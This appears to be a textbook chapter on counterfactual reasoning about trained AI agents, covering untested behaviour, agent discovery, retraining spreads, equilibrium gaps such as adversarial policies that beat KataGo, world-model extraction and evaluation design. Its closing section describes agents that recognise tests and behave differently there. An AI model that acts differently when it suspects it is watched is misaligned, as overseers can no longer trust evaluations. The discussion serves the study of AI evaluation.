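In the hiring game, an analyst can write down the firm's rule, such as "hire every graduate and four in five of the rest", and read off what the firm would have done with a different applicant. A trained policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until it does well in the situations it meets, without solving the game. We can still run the network to see what it does in a new situation, but training may never have tested how it behaves there.

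### Answers that training never tested

Suppose a developer trains the firm's hiring system among workers who never study. The system learns to hire people without degrees. No graduates apply during training, so it gets no feedback on how it treats them. In the solved game, the chance *q* that the firm would hire a graduate could be anything from 0 to 1. But the trained system has a definite *q*, which the developer can measure by giving it some graduate applicants. That measurement correctly answers the post-policy question for this system. However, *q* depends on the network's random starting values and on how it generalises from other applicants, so a second system trained for the same job could have a very different *q*.

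Sometimes nobody can run the system in the new situation, because the situation is too dangerous or hasn't arisen yet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict in such cases from the system's past behaviour. They assume that the system acts as if it maximises its expected payoff in its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in training.

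In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and recovery also depends on blood pressure. After training, the AI has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the training data, including how often each blood pressure level occurs together with recovery under each treatment. The table gives the chance of recovery under each model.

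| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with either model prefers treatment B in training. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would keep choosing B, while an AI with the second would switch to A. An observer can't tell from training records which model the AI has, though observing it in more environments narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that something about a variable has changed but not how.

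They also consider what the AI believes about the fairness and harm of its decisions. Their version of counterfactual fairness requires the expected payoff to stay the same when a protected attribute changes. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, an observer can use past behaviour to narrow the change that the AI expects only to an interval of width 1, which always includes zero. The observer can therefore never conclude that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair.

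Behaviour gives a more useful range for harm, but the published formula for that range is wrong. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of treated patients survive and 50 per cent would survive untreated, the expected harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The formula puts it between 0.3 and 0.5, which are the limits on the share of patients who would survive either way.

### Which system adapts?

A pre-policy question is about what agents would have chosen had they known of a change beforehand, but a frozen network doesn't choose its policy again. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this point by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would have settled on a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently.

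In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to find cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will start going left once it has had a chance to learn this. Unlike the mouse, a rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

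A thermostat also fails the test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about this change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

This suggests a way to answer both kinds of question about a learning system. For a pre-policy question, the experimenter makes the change in every training episode and waits for learning to settle. For a post-policy question, the experimenter waits for learning to settle and then makes the change in a single episode.

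*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the definition of an agent depends on how one draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, such as the rule that produces its choice. If one draws essentially the same model without that separation, their algorithm no longer finds an agent. The paper also objects that the algorithm is theoretical rather than practical. These objections are serious for anyone who wants to discover agents in an unfamiliar system. They matter less for an engineer who controls the training, because changing every episode and changing one episode are different experiments however one draws the model.

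Some trained policies adapt without any change to their weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), each agent's policy takes in its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A network of this kind can respond to new payoffs or to a partner's new habits. A language model's instructions can also describe a change, as when a developer tells a team about its new auditor. By Kenton and colleagues' test, such a network might count as an agent in its own right, at least for changes it can detect.

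Announcing a change to a trained network takes far less computation than retraining it, but it only shows how the network responds with what it has already learned. After retraining with the auditor present, the network might behave quite differently, for example because it has learned which errors the auditor misses.

### Retraining gives a spread of answers

Suppose a developer trains pairs of delivery robots to pass each other in a corridor. Each robot earns 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Both start with the same probability *p* of keeping right, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training strengthens whichever choice currently earns more. Keeping right earns *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so half of the training runs end with both robots keeping right and half with both keeping left.

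Suppose robots that pass on the right earn 1.5 instead. Keeping right then earns 1.5*p*, which is more than the 1 − *p* from keeping left whenever *p* is above 0.4, so 60 per cent of runs end on the right. A developer who retrains a single pair and sees it keep right has learned very little, because half of all pairs would have kept right under the original reward. The developer would need almost 400 runs under each reward to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 60 per cent.

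Would a particular pair that learned to keep left have kept right under the new reward? Its starting tendency was below 0.5. If we keep that starting point, the pair would have switched only if the tendency was between 0.4 and 0.5, which has probability 0.2 given that it was below 0.5. If we draw a new starting point, the probability of keeping right is 0.6. We faced the same choice between keeping the noise and redrawing it in the example of the vehicle that yielded by day.

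A regulator who wants to know what developers would build under a new rule needs the 0.6, since each developer would start from scratch, while an investigator asking about this one pair needs the 0.2. In a large training run, however, changing the rewards soon changes what the agents do and therefore what they learn from, so reusing the original random numbers preserves little of the original run.

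In practice, separate training runs settle on different conventions. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints. Agents trained together reached excellent scores by inventing private meanings for hints, but their scores fell sharply when they were paired with agents from other runs of the same training procedure. If we ask how an agent's partner would have read a different hint, the answer can therefore depend on the run, even when the game, the algorithm and the level of skill are the same. The answer to a pre-policy question about trained agents should usually be a distribution over training runs. This distribution corresponds to the set of equilibria in a solved game, but it also shows how often training produces each outcome.

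### How far trained agents are from equilibrium

If trained agents reliably reached an equilibrium, an analyst could solve the changed game instead of retraining. To test whether agents have reached one, researchers can freeze all but one of them and train a replacement for the remaining agent. The replacement's extra payoff over the original agent is a lower bound on how far the agents are from equilibrium, since a better training method might have found a stronger replacement.

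In the board game Go, the bound was very large. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, and reported in 2023 that the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games. No opponent could win that often against an equilibrium strategy. In work published in 2025, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of defending such programs. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would have predicted that no opponent could consistently beat KataGo, and would have been wrong about the games that matter in a safety investigation.

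Go is also a favourable case because one player's gain is the other's loss and programs can practise against themselves endlessly. Training is harder when interests partly conflict and partly agree. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy on past data, as if the environment stayed the same. But the environment contains other agents that are also learning, so each agent adapts to opponents that have since changed. This often leads to poor behaviour in social dilemmas.

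Language models depart from equilibrium in other ways. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play short repeated games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. It did badly in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, and taking turns is the obvious solution. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner took turns. It predicted the turn-taking when asked for the partner's next move, so its choices did not reliably show what it could predict. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

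Frequent cooperation can be consistent with equilibrium. When players meet repeatedly and don't know which round will be the last, many patterns of play can be equilibria, including steady cooperation backed by a threat of retaliation. The model in the previous section that cooperated far more often after researchers rewrote its history may have been following such a strategy. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a different strategy would have earned the model more against the same partners.

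### A game built from trained policies

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a compromise between assuming equilibrium and observing what agents do. The analyst collects a few trained policies for each agent, simulates every combination and records the average payoffs in a table. The table defines an ordinary game in which each move is a whole policy, and the analyst can solve it exactly. In a common extension, the analyst trains a new policy to do well against the solution, adds it to the table and solves the game again, repeating this until new policies no longer improve the payoff.

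To answer a pre-policy question, the analyst reruns the simulations with the change in place and solves the new table. The solution shows how agents would choose among these policies if they knew of the change. This method needs no retraining when suitable policies already exist, so it is useful for questions such as which of several available negotiating programs firms would use under a new rule.

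The answer depends on which policies are in the table. In the second environment of the prisoner's dilemma with inclinations, for example, a table that leaves out "do the opposite" has mutual betrayal as its only equilibrium, so the analyst would miss the equilibrium that is better for both players. A rule change can also make a policy worthwhile that nobody had reason to train before. An analyst who forecasts the effects of a new rule should therefore train some new policies under it, instead of only rescoring the old ones.

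### When the other agent is a copy

Many deployed agents share a model. Two firms may use the same language model to negotiate, so each firm's agent faces a near copy of itself. Game theory normally assumes that when one agent considers a different choice, the others' choices stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

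In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player serves one year if both stay silent and two if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five. Whatever the other player does, betraying shortens a player's sentence by at least a year. But suppose a player thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*, and so expects to serve 5 − 4*r* years if it stays silent and 2*r* years if it betrays. Then it expects a shorter sentence from silence whenever *r* is above 5/6. Two exact copies that reason this way, with *r* = 1, would both stay silent.

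Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's behaviour is optimal given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is optimal given what each agent believes about itself, the others and the connection between them. They prove that their agents come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the truth about the world that contains it. This condition is hard to meet because the truth includes the other agents' beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that meet it by starting with beliefs over all computable worlds and favouring the simpler ones, a calculation that no practical system can carry out.

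Agents' beliefs can also stop changing while still being wrong about situations that never arose. For example, two agents that have always betrayed each other may predict each other perfectly but be wrong about what would have happened if one of them had stayed silent.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether such reasoning is rational. An analyst can mostly avoid the dispute by stating what the counterfactual changes. Overriding a single message from one copy leaves the other copy as it was, just as the other riflemen still fire when Bob does not, but training the shared model differently would have changed both copies. "What if this agent had been more cautious?" could refer to either change, and the second is often more realistic for agents that run on one set of weights.

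### Reading a model of the world out of an agent

The structural equations behind counterfactuals are often unknown, but perhaps a capable agent has already learned something like them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps, and that always succeeds with at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

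√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

We can extract the estimate without looking inside the agent, by offering it bets. Suppose a gate opens with probability 0.3 each time it is pushed. The agent's goal is to bet with its first action on either "at most *k* openings" or "more than *k*", then push the gate ten times. A perfect agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 or less and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 suggests a probability of 0.3.

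For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201. For an event with probability 0.01, the error with goals of 51 steps is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability. Relative to the probability, the guarantee is therefore weakest for rare events, such as an unusual reaction by another agent. An agent whose goals depend only on the next state need not have learned any of these probabilities.

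The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. The experiment used an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent tested failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, yet the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was much simpler than one in which a language model negotiates a contract.

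*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It allows agents that randomise, provided *δ* is below one half. This limit is natural for the method, because an agent that knew nothing and tossed a coin on every bet would achieve half of the best possible result. The result also covers agents that see only part of the state, but the goals are still about the true state, and an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the hidden part of the state.

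Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average over the bets. When the agent sees the whole state, this is again enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi proves a weaker result, that its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

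An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns causes more directly. It applies to agents that keep performing well after many different changes to their environment and know which change has occurred. In almost all environments, such an agent must have learned a causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, and the model becomes exact as its performance becomes perfect. But the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the other variables that affect its payoff. It would apply to a doctor assessing a patient's risk, but not to a firm whose price influences a rival. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to tasks like the firm's.

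### What such a model could answer

In a multi-agent system, each agent's environment includes the other agents. If the others' policies are fixed and depend only on a state that every agent can observe, their reactions are part of the environment's transition probabilities. A model extracted from one agent could then predict how the others would respond to an intervention, which would be useful where the agent knows its environment better than its overseers do. If the others keep learning, the transition probabilities change and the theorems no longer apply, so the model cannot answer pre-policy questions about them.

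It can't settle counterfactuals about a particular event either. Nayebi proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities generally doesn't determine them, so the analyst still needs an assumption about noise, as with the vehicle that yielded by day. A deterministic environment needs no such assumption, because its transition probabilities are the structural equations.

The theorems show only that a policy contains this information. The agent may not use it to plan, and its behavior in a particular case may depend on other things.

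### The cost of the calculation

Each added agent doubles the number of groups, which already makes responsibility hard to divide. The problem is worse when every group needs many reruns. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, including the empty one, so 20 reruns per group take 20,480 runs. If each comparison requires retraining the agents outside the group, as it would when we ask what those agents could have achieved at their best, even ten agents are too many for most developers.

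Tables of trained policies also grow quickly. Six agents with five policies each have 15,625 combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only 210 of these are distinct, which makes the analysis much easier.

Private information also makes planning harder. A single agent that can't see the whole state needs only a belief about the state, which it can update. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when there are several agents, each must also form beliefs about what the others have seen, because their next actions depend on it. A joint probability distribution over the state and every agent's history is enough for prediction. Even for a single agent planning over a limited number of steps, nobody expects an efficient general method for finding an optimal plan. For a team whose members see different things, computer scientists have proved that no efficient method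 can work in every case. Researchers can still solve small or specially structured problems, and training often finds good policies without solving the whole problem. But an analyst usually cannot compare such a policy with the best one.

### Agents that recognise a test

Reruns also assume that the agent behaves as it would have in use. A capable agent may notice signs that it is being tested, such as imitation tools or an implausible customer, and may change its behaviour in response. For example, if training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, the agent may be more cautious whenever a situation looks like one, even without any intention to mislead.

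The rerun then changes both the step that the investigator chose and the agent's evidence about whether the situation is real. Rerunning the episode without changing the step helps to separate these effects. If this unchanged rerun differs from the original, something about the rerun has affected the agent. But if the original episode was also a test, the two may match even though the agent behaves differently in actual use. More realistic tests make the signs of testing harder for the agent to detect, and records from actual use provide an independent comparison. Neither can show what the agent would have done in a real situation that has never occurred.
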